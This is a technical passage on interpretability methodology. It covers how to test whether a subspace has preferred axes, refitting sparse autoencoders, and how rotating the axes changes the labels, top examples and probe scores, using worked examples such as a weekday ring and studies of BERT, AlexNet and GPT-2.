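A researcher who has a candidate subspace but no task can start with a statistical test. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces one for CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. The null hypothesis is that the distribution of embeddings looks the same from every direction. If the data are consistent with that, there is no reason to name any axes.

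The test has four steps.

1. Put the embeddings of $n$ images in a matrix and compute its leading left singular vectors $U$, which give each image's coordinates after rescaling to equal variance. Without the rescaling, unequal variances alone would look like a preferred direction. Drop the first column, which mostly reflects the mean.
2. Compute a statistic of $U$. One is the average absolute excess kurtosis of the columns, and the other is the highest varimax score that any rotation of $U$ can reach.
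3. Make surrogate data by turning every row of $U$ with its own random rotation. Each image keeps its distance from the origin, but any shared direction disappears. Recompute the statistic, and repeat many times.
4. Take as the p-value the share of surrogates that score at least as high as the real data.

For ImageNet photographs, the kurtosis and varimax statistics both lay well outside the surrogates' range. The test correctly found no significant difference from the surrogates for images of pure noise (p = 0.62 for kurtosis and 0.81 for varimax) or for random numbers that never passed through CLIP (p = 0.55 and 0.60).

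Keeping each row's length is the best part of the design, as the cross plane shows. If we rotate every input by its own random angle, the plane no longer has preferred axes, but the average excess kurtosis along any direction is still 5.25. Comparing that figure with the Gaussian value of zero would wrongly suggest that the plane had preferred axes. The varimax score does separate the two cases, at about 0.146 for the surrogates with 10,000 inputs and 0.18 for the real cross.

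The test finds no preferred axes on the ring. Its seven clumps are not the same in every direction, but neither statistic changes with the angle. The same is true of the twelve months. A high p-value therefore means that the test found no preferred axes with this statistic, and another statistic might still detect the clumps.

A low p-value shows that the data favor some directions, but not that those directions form a single perpendicular set. For example, ImageNet has a thousand classes, and clusters of similar images could make CLIP's embeddings sensitive to rotation even if the clusters lay along no common axes. The test also doesn't check whether the coordinates are independent, as the uniqueness theorem for varimax requires. Zhao and colleagues caution that it doesn't handle structured noise. They also expect its power to fall as one keeps more singular vectors, so it can miss a few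 real axes in a large subspace.

### Refitting and leftover dependence

A second check is to fit the axes separately on each half of the data and see whether both fits find the same axes. Each fit should start from its own randomly rotated basis. Where the objective is nearly flat, an optimizer may hardly move, and two fits from the same start will then agree even if the data don't favor those axes.

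The agreement also needs to be compared with that between random bases. In a plane, any two orthonormal bases lie within 45 degrees of each other, ignoring order and sign, and matched axes of two random bases have an average cosine of 0.90, which could be mistaken for excellent agreement. In 32 dimensions, an axis's best match in a random basis has a cosine of only about 0.4, so the check is far more informative there.

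If the axes change between fits, either the subspace has no preferred axes or they are too weak to detect in the sample. Axes that recur reflect something in the data, but it may be unimportant. For example, PCA axes recur whenever their variances differ clearly, whether or not the axes are meaningful. Two halves of one corpus also share its peculiarities, so comparing fits on them wouldn't reveal that ICA's axes for the four seasons depend on the corpus.

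The third check measures how much the chosen coordinates still depend on one another. If they share almost no information, the researcher has found independent parts. If they share a lot at every rotation, as on the ring, independence gives no reason to split the plane. Grid estimates of mutual information are biased upward, by roughly 0.1 bits for 10,000 points on a 40-by-40 grid and by more for smaller samples. Shuffling one coordinate across inputs removes any real dependence, so the estimate that remains is bias.

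Low dependence between every pair of axes doesn't guarantee that all the axes are jointly independent. For example, three coordinates can be pairwise independent even though any two determine the third. Testing a 32-dimensional block would require comparing groups of axes under many rotations, which the indices of Engels and colleagues don't do because their code handles only planes. Low dependence also doesn't prove that the axes are unique. Every pair of axes in a Gaussian cloud passes this check, and only the other two checks show that no pair is special.

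### Training sparse autoencoders more than once

Researchers have used refitting most on sparse autoencoders, where two runs that differ only in their random starting weights can learn different directions. In the largest such comparison covered here, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a direction as recurring in another run if its cosine similarity with some direction in that run was at least 0.7. About 52% of directions recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

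Together, those unstable directions concentrated in a part of activation space that was much the same from run to run, so they did not look like pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs recover the same subspace but different axes within it. To show that this can happen, they built artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 more confined to a single plane. The ordinary features recurred in nearly every run, whereas those in the plane recurred about a quarter of the time.

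The evidence is weaker for GPT-2 itself. The unstable directions had an effective rank of 59 to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, so the shared region has some 450 to 500 dimensions. Agreement between two runs on so large a region is little evidence about whether it contains small planes with free axes. Gerasimov and colleagues present such planes as one mechanism and don't claim that they explain every unstable direction. The 20 features in their artificial plane did exist, so directions can be unstable because the method failed to find the right ones.

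Stability also depends on the autoencoder. One that penalized absolute values instead of fixing the number of active directions had only 0.3% unstable directions, but its reconstruction explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. More training reduced instability at first, but about 8% of directions were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few directions recurred, but automatic labels for them could still score well, so a good label does not show that a direction will recur when the autoencoder is refitted.

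Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that directions with close neighbors recurred more often than isolated ones on Pythia-70m. They had expected the reverse, because directions in crowded regions should be the least stable if rotational freedom causes most of the instability. Crowding also predicted stability better than any of the five other statistics they tried. They ruled out two trivial explanations. When they rotated one of the two dictionaries at random, no direction had a match and crowding no longer predicted stability. Without the rotation, matched directions were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had correlations near zero.

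The weekday ring suggests how both studies could be right. If the data form seven clumps, each run tends to place a direction on each clump, so the directions are crowded but stable across runs. If the data fill a circle evenly, the directions can sit anywhere. When Engels and colleagues trained small autoencoders on such a circle, the directions spread out around it with no natural positions, as expected from Bhalla and colleagues' account of tiling. So stability alone is not evidence for a preferred pair of axes.

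Both large comparisons also gave every run the same data in the same order, so neither tests what happens on a new sample. Lim and colleagues note that using the same data and order probably makes directions easier to match.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, set a stricter standard. They consider an autoencoder nearly identifiable if two runs on unlimited data yield almost the same directions and also almost the same coefficients for each input, up to order and sign. Stable directions aren't enough for this, because they prove that for some dictionaries a second encoder can reconstruct the data equally well with different coefficients. Their remedy is a condition on the dictionary $D$. Take the directions active on either of two random inputs, and let $z$ be any set of coefficients on them. Then

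$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

should hold for a small $\delta$, so that those directions are nearly perpendicular. If it does, if reconstruction is good and if the inputs are varied enough, they prove that both the directions and the coefficients are nearly unique.

Seven directions on the weekday ring fail badly because days three apart have a cosine of −0.90. Equal coefficients on both almost cancel, so $\delta$ has to be at least 0.90. On artificial data with 4,096 random directions, the most elaborate version of Nelson and colleagues' method was almost perfectly stable, with an average similarity of 0.999 between matched directions. On Pythia-160M the same version reached only 0.797, slightly below the 0.813 of a standard autoencoder. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower stability to the optimization. Real activations may also contain features with no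 unique directions, in which case better optimization alone won't make the method as stable as it was on artificial data.

### A subspace with two good descriptions

On the plane of the four seasons, two neurons could read along axes that don't fit together. Interpretability researchers have debated a larger imaginary case of this kind. Suppose that a model represents a thousand animals as directions in a 50-dimensional subspace, and that fifty other directions there stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits read the animal directions, for instance to recall a fact about elephants. Others read the attributes, perhaps to infer that a furry pet may trouble people with allergies. With animal directions $f_i$ and attribute directions $g_j$, one can write an activation in either of two ways,

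$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad x = \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j g_j,$$

but adding the two sums gives $2x$. Halving every coefficient repairs the total, but the coefficients then no longer match the values that the circuits read. If a researcher describes everything by animals, a circuit that reads size appears to have a thousand small inputs. In terms of attributes, the elephant circuit has fifty.

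A neuron with a threshold at 0.6 could pick out elephants in a 50-dimensional subspace, provided that one animal is present at a time and similar animals aren't packed much more closely than random directions. Random directions in 50 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.14, so if the animals' directions were random, only about one of the half-million pairs would exceed 0.6. In the plane of the weekday ring, a neuron that reads the direction midway between Saturday and Sunday gets 0.90 on those two days and at most 0.22 on the others, so it can detect weekends while seven other neurons detect single days in the same plane.

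The statistical checks would probably mislead here. If each attribute varies across the animals roughly like a Gaussian, nothing in the activations distinguishes the attribute axes. An axis pointing at one animal would have an excess kurtosis of about 2 when all animals are equally common, so varimax would tend to point some of its fifty axes at individual animals. Because any new sample contains the same animals, those axes could well score higher than the surrogates and reappear on refitting, but a researcher would still have missed most of the animals and all of the attributes.

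Some participants objected that this model has no real concept of an elephant. If an elephant is just the sum of its usual attributes, the attributes are the basic units, and the model can't distinguish a tiny, furry, pink elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. A real elephant feature would need its own direction that stays the same when the attributes change. One response was that the circuits that read the elephant direction give it its special role. Treating the attributes as basic doesn't make those circuits easier to recognize among fifty connections. The model could also represent a tiny elephant approximately, with some interference, by adding the "tiny" direction to the elephant direction.

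Another critic argued that further training could leave circuits without a shared representation of an elephant. A circuit learned later might detect elephants using one more attribute, while an older circuit kept using the old combination. The reply was that ordinary features can drift in the same way, and that a good tool should show two related directions instead of merging them.

A third suggestion was that sparse dictionary learning might recover all 1,050 directions. The dictionary can include them, but the attributes are not sparse when an animal is present, and the doubled sum prevents the coefficients from matching what both kinds of circuit read. One participant preferred choosing the shortest description for each input, such as "rabbit, and a bit cuter than usual", which means having no fixed set of axes.

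The example refutes the assumption that a single set of axes must suit every circuit, although the objection about basic units is reasonable as a view of what deserves the word "concept". Participants in the debate offered intuitions about how often trained networks contain such subspaces, but no measurements.

### One set of axes, none, or several

The checks give different patterns for the three outcomes.

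| Check | One preferred set | None | Several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score against rotated surrogates | Clearly higher | About the same | Either |
| Refit from random starts | Same axes return | Axes differ | One set may return each time |
| Dependence between the chosen axes | Low, if the parts are independent | High, except in a Gaussian cloud | Either |
| Directions that later components read | Cluster on the axes | Spread out, or depend on an angle | Fall into several sets |

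The last column describes the case that is hard to recognize from activations. For example, the inputs in a plane might lie along two pairs of perpendicular axes, one pair rotated 45 degrees from the other, with each input on only one axis. If inputs fall on the first pair twice as often, varimax returns that pair and misses the second, even though its score beats the surrogates and it returns the same axes on every large sample. If both pairs are equally common, their fourth powers balance, so every angle scores the same and the plane appears to have no preferred axes. Ruling out a second set of axes therefore requires checking which directions the later layers read, or editing the activation along each candidate axis and seeing what changes.

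## How the choice of axes changes the labels

A researcher who finds that a plane has no preferred axes can still choose an arbitrary pair, list the top-activating examples for each axis and label it. The weekday ring shows how convincing such labels can be and how much they depend on the chosen pair.

### Two readings of one ring

The first axis initially points toward Monday, and the second is perpendicular to it. The last two columns give the coordinates after rotating both axes by 45 degrees.

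| Day | First axis | Second axis | First axis, turned | Second axis, turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 | −0.33 | 0.94 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 | −0.94 | 0.33 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.53 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 | −0.11 | −0.99 |

Monday ranks highest on the first axis, with Tuesday and Sunday tied behind it, so "Monday" is the obvious label. The second axis has Wednesday and Tuesday at the top and Saturday and Sunday at the bottom, so it could be labelled "midweek versus weekend". After the axes are rotated, Tuesday and Monday rank highest on one, and Thursday and Wednesday on the other. Neither axis now separates the weekend from the other days, because Friday and Saturday are at the bottom of one, and Sunday and Monday are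 at the bottom of the other. The new labels might be "early in the week" and "Wednesday and Thursday", although the activations and their reconstructions are the same as before.

A label can pass a test on new text even if the choice of axis was arbitrary. Suppose "midweek versus weekend" means +1 for Tuesday to Thursday, −1 for Saturday and Sunday, and 0 for the other two days. These predictions correlate at 0.96 with the second axis. For the first turned axis, predicting +1 for Monday to Wednesday, −1 for Friday and Saturday, and 0 otherwise gives a correlation of 0.98. Every axis in the plane has some label of this kind that scores about 0.96 or better. The test therefore confirms that the label fits the axis, but showing that the network uses the axis would take other evidence, such as a later neuron that reads along it.

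On the cross plane, the choice of axes affects how good the labels can be. In this example, +1 and −1 on the first coordinate stand for legal and medical text, and on the second for French and German. Each end of each true axis then has one simple label. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, one of them points between "legal" and "French". Among 10,000 inputs, about 25 are both legal and French and score 1.41 on this axis. About 450 are only legal and another 450 only French, and these score 0.71.

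A researcher who reads the top twenty examples will therefore see only French legal texts and label the axis "French legal text". But that label fits only 25 of the 925 inputs that score 0.71 or more. After reading examples from the middle of the range, the researcher could correct the label to "legal or French". The corrected label is accurate, but it combines two concepts that the true axes separate.

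### Convincing labels for random directions

The idea that almost any direction can look meaningful goes back at least to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They compared the top-activating images for single units with those for random directions. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Photographs in AlexNet, an early image classifier, gave similar results. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the whole space carries the meaning, rather than the individual units. They judged a few rows of images by eye and did not measure how well each description fitted.

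*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) compared single coordinates with random directions in the final hidden state of BERT, a language model from 2018. Each set of ten sentences contained the top sentences for a coordinate, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. Annotators marked any pattern they noticed, without knowing which sets were drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for coordinates, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of those drawn at random. The patterns for coordinates and random directions were also about equally strong, covering nearly seven of the ten sentences on average.

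The apparent meaning of a coordinate changed with the text collection. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from a collection of online questions were about what particular songs mean. Those from Wikipedia described historical events with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase. Across four collections, annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per coordinate.

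Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of this illusion to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences farthest out in any direction are then likely to be neighbors and to have something in common, even if the direction represents nothing. The same thing happens on the ring of days, where the two top days on any axis are always adjacent. Each text collection also occupied its own region of the space, so the top sentences for a given direction came from a different cluster in each collection. Outliers also contributed. In the collection of questions, the most distant 1% of sentences supplied 48% of all top activations, although the illusion persisted when the researchers left those sentences out.

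Some of the patterns may have come from the annotators, since one found a pattern in 56% of the sets they saw, while another recorded 1.6 patterns per set. But some words became steadily more or less frequent along a coordinate in all four collections, so BERT does have a few directions with a stable meaning.

The most informative result for choosing axes is that single coordinates did no better than random directions. No nonlinearity acts on the coordinates of BERT's final hidden state one at a time, so the architecture gives little reason to expect meaning to line up with them. The result is weaker evidence about neurons inside an MLP layer, or about axes chosen by ICA or varimax.

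### When a rotation destroys the labels

*Network Dissection* (2017) put the claim about random directions to a stricter test. The researchers collected images in which people had outlined 1,197 concepts, such as objects, materials and textures. For each unit they marked the regions where its activation was in its own top 0.5%, over the whole collection. They then compared those regions with the outlines of each concept $c$:

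$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\text{area in both unit } k\text{'s regions and concept } c}{\text{area in either}}.$$

A unit counted as a detector if this overlap exceeded 0.04, and its label was its best-matching concept. A layer's score was the number of different concepts detected.

Network Dissection applied a random rotation to the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The rotated axes detected 80% fewer concepts than the original units, and in partial rotations the number fell as the axes turned farther. If meaning were equally available in every direction, the number should have stayed about the same. The threshold for a match, an intersection over union of 0.04, is low enough to admit some poor matches, but the same threshold applied to both sets of axes.

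*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a 2017 follow-up by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues had seen no difference. The top images for one rotated axis consistently showed heads, much like those for the best single unit, but over the whole collection the axis overlapped with heads less than that unit did. Such a difference may not show in a handful of top images, just as the mixture on the cross plane did not show in the top twenty examples.

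A nonlinearity acts on each of these units, so the result supports taking axes from the network's computation where the architecture provides them. However, a random rotation is a weak baseline. Doumanoglou and colleagues later found sparse rotations that overlapped more with human concepts than the networks' own channels did.

*Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023) made a related comparison in language models. It tested how well different sets of directions, including several from earlier studies, represented concepts such as plural nouns, past-tense verbs and repeated tokens. Neurons in the first layer of each MLP, which are again the directions on which a nonlinearity acts, represented the concepts best. However, as in *Network Dissection*, a person chose the concepts in advance, so the best-scoring axes are the ones that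 best match a human list.

### Finding the intruder

A word intrusion test can check whether an axis of word vectors has a clear theme, without needing a list of concepts. A judge sees the top few words of the axis together with a word that doesn't belong, and tries to pick out the odd one. This should be easy if the theme is clear. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that Park and colleagues used the test in 2017 on word vectors that they had rotated to leave only a few large values in each row or column.

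Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, compared ICA axes with the original axes of 512-dimensional vectors. They tested both ends of every axis by mixing one intruder with four top words and asking human judges to find it. The judges succeeded 42% of the time on ICA axes and 31% on the original axes, compared with 20% for guessing, so ICA roughly doubled the margin over chance. Since most axes seem to have a theme at only one end, Musil and Mareček estimated that the practical maximum is near 50%.

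People can agree on what a group of words seems to have in common even when the axis offers little support for it. On the original axes, the judges agreed on a wrong word in 120 cases and on the right word in 90. On ICA axes, they agreed on a wrong word in 82 cases and on the right word in 190.

Musil and Mareček repeated the test with language models as judges and added PCA to the comparison. GPT-3.5 found the intruder in about 467 of 1,024 cases for ICA, 292 for the original axes and 274 for PCA. They presented each set of words in five different orders because the model tended to pick words in certain positions.

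*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* comes closest to a fair comparison of the rules. It applies four of them to the same whitened 300-dimensional word vectors, and the results are all rotations of one another, so they differ only in their axes. The score measures how far a random intruder word is from an axis's top five words, relative to the distances among those five. It was 1.57 for ICA, 1.26 for varimax, 1.13 for PCA and 1.04 for ZCA, a kind of whitening that keeps the axes close to the original ones. The choice of rule therefore matters a good deal in this space, and PCA is barely better than keeping the axes close to the originals.

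Adding more directions can help too. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), agreement among human judges rose from 57% on ordinary dense vectors to 71% on sparse vectors with more directions than the dense ones had dimensions.

All these tests use only the few words at the end of an axis. On the ring, "Tuesday, Monday" and "Thursday, Wednesday" are both coherent groups, and any judge would spot "hamster" in either. A high score therefore shows only that an axis ends in a cluster of related words, which can be true of many axes at once.

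### Automated label scores

For language models, researchers have mostly replaced human judges with other models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used a method from OpenAI in which a language model predicts activations from a written description, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The later test of SASA's labels is similar. Among the first five directions of one autoencoder, the score ranged from −0.11 for a direction described as "actions performed by a subject or object" to 0.57 for one that responds to the digit 5 and, more weakly, to names.

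Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 directions of each kind in the residual stream. Overall, SAE directions scored far higher than the stream's own coordinates, random directions, PCA axes and ICA axes, but the lead shrank with depth. By layer 4, ICA was comparable with the SAE, and in the final layer the SAE was hardly better than the alternatives. They point out that directions in late layers are often easiest to understand by their effect on the output, which the labeling model was not shown.

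The ICA result may also be too low. Liu and Han argue that this comparison used an unoptimized version of FastICA, but they audited only ICA axes, so their results can't determine the ranking.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports in an appendix that, in vision models, SAE directions scored as more interpretable than single neurons, but directions found by k-means clustering scored higher still. K-means only groups nearby activations. If a direction can score well just by pointing at a cluster, a good label may describe a group of similar inputs but give little information about how the network divides its space.

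*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a later version of the score, which is the share of passages correctly classified as activating or not activating the direction. Scoring thousands of directions this way takes little compute, but the score doesn't measure how strongly each passage activates them. On the turned cross, for example, it could not distinguish the inputs at 1.41 from those at 0.71.

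In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how well labels score when the model has learned nothing. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then gave a language model a direction's label and passages with some tokens marked, and asked it to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the direction.

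The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but in the smallest, the random networks scored clearly lower. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the embedding of every token with fresh noise each time the token occurred, and scores fell almost to chance. So the labels depend on regularities in the text but need not depend on anything the network has learned. The control that Gerasimov and colleagues ran on a GPT-2 with random weights supports the same conclusion.

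Labels for directions in a random network can be correct, because a network with random weights still passes along the identity of the input token, and a direction that responds to one token is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low at every depth in random networks. They recommend routine comparison with randomized networks. When the question is about axes, it is just as necessary to compare with the scores of labels written for random rotations of the same subspace.

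### Why some benchmarks can't see a rotation

Other benchmarks avoid verbal labels and train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the coordinates. Whether a probe can favor one set of axes over another depends on how many coordinates it may use. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, prove the simple half of this. Let a linear probe with weights $a$ give the output $a^\top z$, and turn the axes so that the coordinates become $z' = Q^\top z$. The probe with weights $a' = Q^\top a$ then gives

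$$a'^\top z' = a^\top Q\,Q^\top z = a^\top z$$

for every input. Any prediction that was possible before the turn is still possible after it. The new weights also have the same length as the old ones, so a probe trained with the usual penalty on squared weights reaches the same predictions. A penalty on absolute values would break the tie, because it favors weights that are mostly zero.

Zhou and colleagues had already seen something similar in practice. They retrained the upper layers of AlexNet on a randomly rotated copy of a lower layer's output and got 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% without the rotation. The rotation removed most of the concept detectors but barely changed accuracy, because the retrained layers could use every coordinate.

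The performance of a probe restricted to a few coordinates can depend on the choice of axes. On the ring, a probe with one coordinate and one threshold can use the first pair of axes to separate Monday, Wednesday or Saturday from the other six days, because each of these is alone at the end of an axis. After a 45-degree turn, it can separate Tuesday, Thursday, Friday or Sunday, the four it couldn't separate before. The first pair would therefore do better on a benchmark that tested for Monday, and the second on one that tested for Tuesday. A probe with both coordinates can separate any day on any axes, since a straight line can cut any one corner off a heptagon.

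The results differ for the cross, where a single threshold on the true axes identifies legal text perfectly. After the turn, the best single coordinate averages about 95% accuracy over legal and other texts, because it confuses legal text with French text. The true axes do better for all four simple properties, but worse if the benchmark tests for "French legal text", which a threshold on the turned axis identifies perfectly.

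The sparse probing test in SAEBench, the benchmark set on which ICA beat PCA, is of this restricted kind. Gupte and colleagues used 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing a profession or a programming language, and let the probe use only the one, two or five most relevant coordinates. A basis scores well if it concentrates those properties in few coordinates. Such a basis is useful to someone who wants short explanations in the same terms, but its score is weaker evidence about which concepts are basic to the network, because people chose the tasks.

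Gupte and colleagues used both kinds of probe to study models trained repeatedly on their own output. After five rounds on Pythia-160M, retuning the original sparse autoencoder mostly restored its reconstruction quality. Probes that could use all its directions did about as well as in a matched model trained on real text, but probes limited to a few directions still did worse. The information was still there but spread over more directions. In Gemma-2-2B the pattern was inconsistent. Gupte and colleagues stress that the argument about rotations shows only that such a gap between the probes can happen, not that retuning rotated anything.

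### What each rule would have you write

In the three example planes, the rules lead to different notes about the same activations. The table assumes an SAE with enough directions and a cosine threshold of 0.85 for preimages.

| Rule | Weekday ring | Cross plane | Four seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Two contrasts between groups of days, set by sampling noise | Two axes at a chance angle, usually mixing subject and language | Two contrasts at a chance angle |
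| ICA | Two contrasts, set by sampling noise | Legal versus medical; French versus German | Spring versus autumn and summer versus winter on general text; pairs of adjacent seasons on weather reports |
| Varimax | Two contrasts, set by sampling noise | Legal versus medical; French versus German | Spring versus autumn; summer versus winter |
| SAE directions | The seven days | The four properties, perhaps with extra directions for combinations | The four seasons |
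| Preimages | The seven days | The four properties and their four combinations | The four seasons |

Rules that choose a pair of axes produce contrasts, which are the labels most likely to change with the rule. The names of individual days and seasons come up whenever a method describes places in the plane instead. If several rules lead to the same description, it probably depends more on the activations and less on the choice of axes. "Midweek versus weekend" appears under only some rotations, so without further evidence, the choice of axes explains it better than the activations do.

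Preimages avoid the choice of axes but still require a cosine threshold, which can change the label. With a threshold of 0.6 instead of 0.85, the preimage of a Monday would also include Tuesday and Sunday, which each have a cosine of 0.62 with Monday, and the label might become "around Monday".

No published study appears to apply all five rules inside one subspace discovered in a language model and compare the resulting labels. The word-vector contest covers PCA, ICA and varimax, but not SAE directions or preimages, and it concerns a complete set of word vectors. Cunningham and colleagues compared whole layers. Huang and Hahn used only preimages to label the subspaces that NDM found. One of those subspaces would be a good place to start, because Huang and Hahn's patching tests have already shown that the model uses it. Annotators could label each set of examples without knowing which rule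 produced it, with random rotations included as a control.

### What to disclose with a label

Until someone runs that comparison, researchers who label an axis inside a subspace should give readers enough detail to judge the label. They should identify the subspace and the model, layer and text used to find it. They should also state the rule that set the axes, including any random starting point, even if the rule was to keep the axes that came out of training. They should then rotate the axes using a different rule and print the new labels next to the old ones.

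The last item is a test on inputs that weren't used to write the label. Those inputs should cover the whole range of activation and come from more than one kind of text. The score means little without the scores of labels written for random rotations of the same subspace. For the weekday plane, an entry might read: "PCA axes; second axis labeled 'midweek versus weekend'; correlation 0.96 on new text; after a 45-degree turn, 'early in the week versus Friday and Saturday', correlation 0.98." These results give no reason to prefer the first label.
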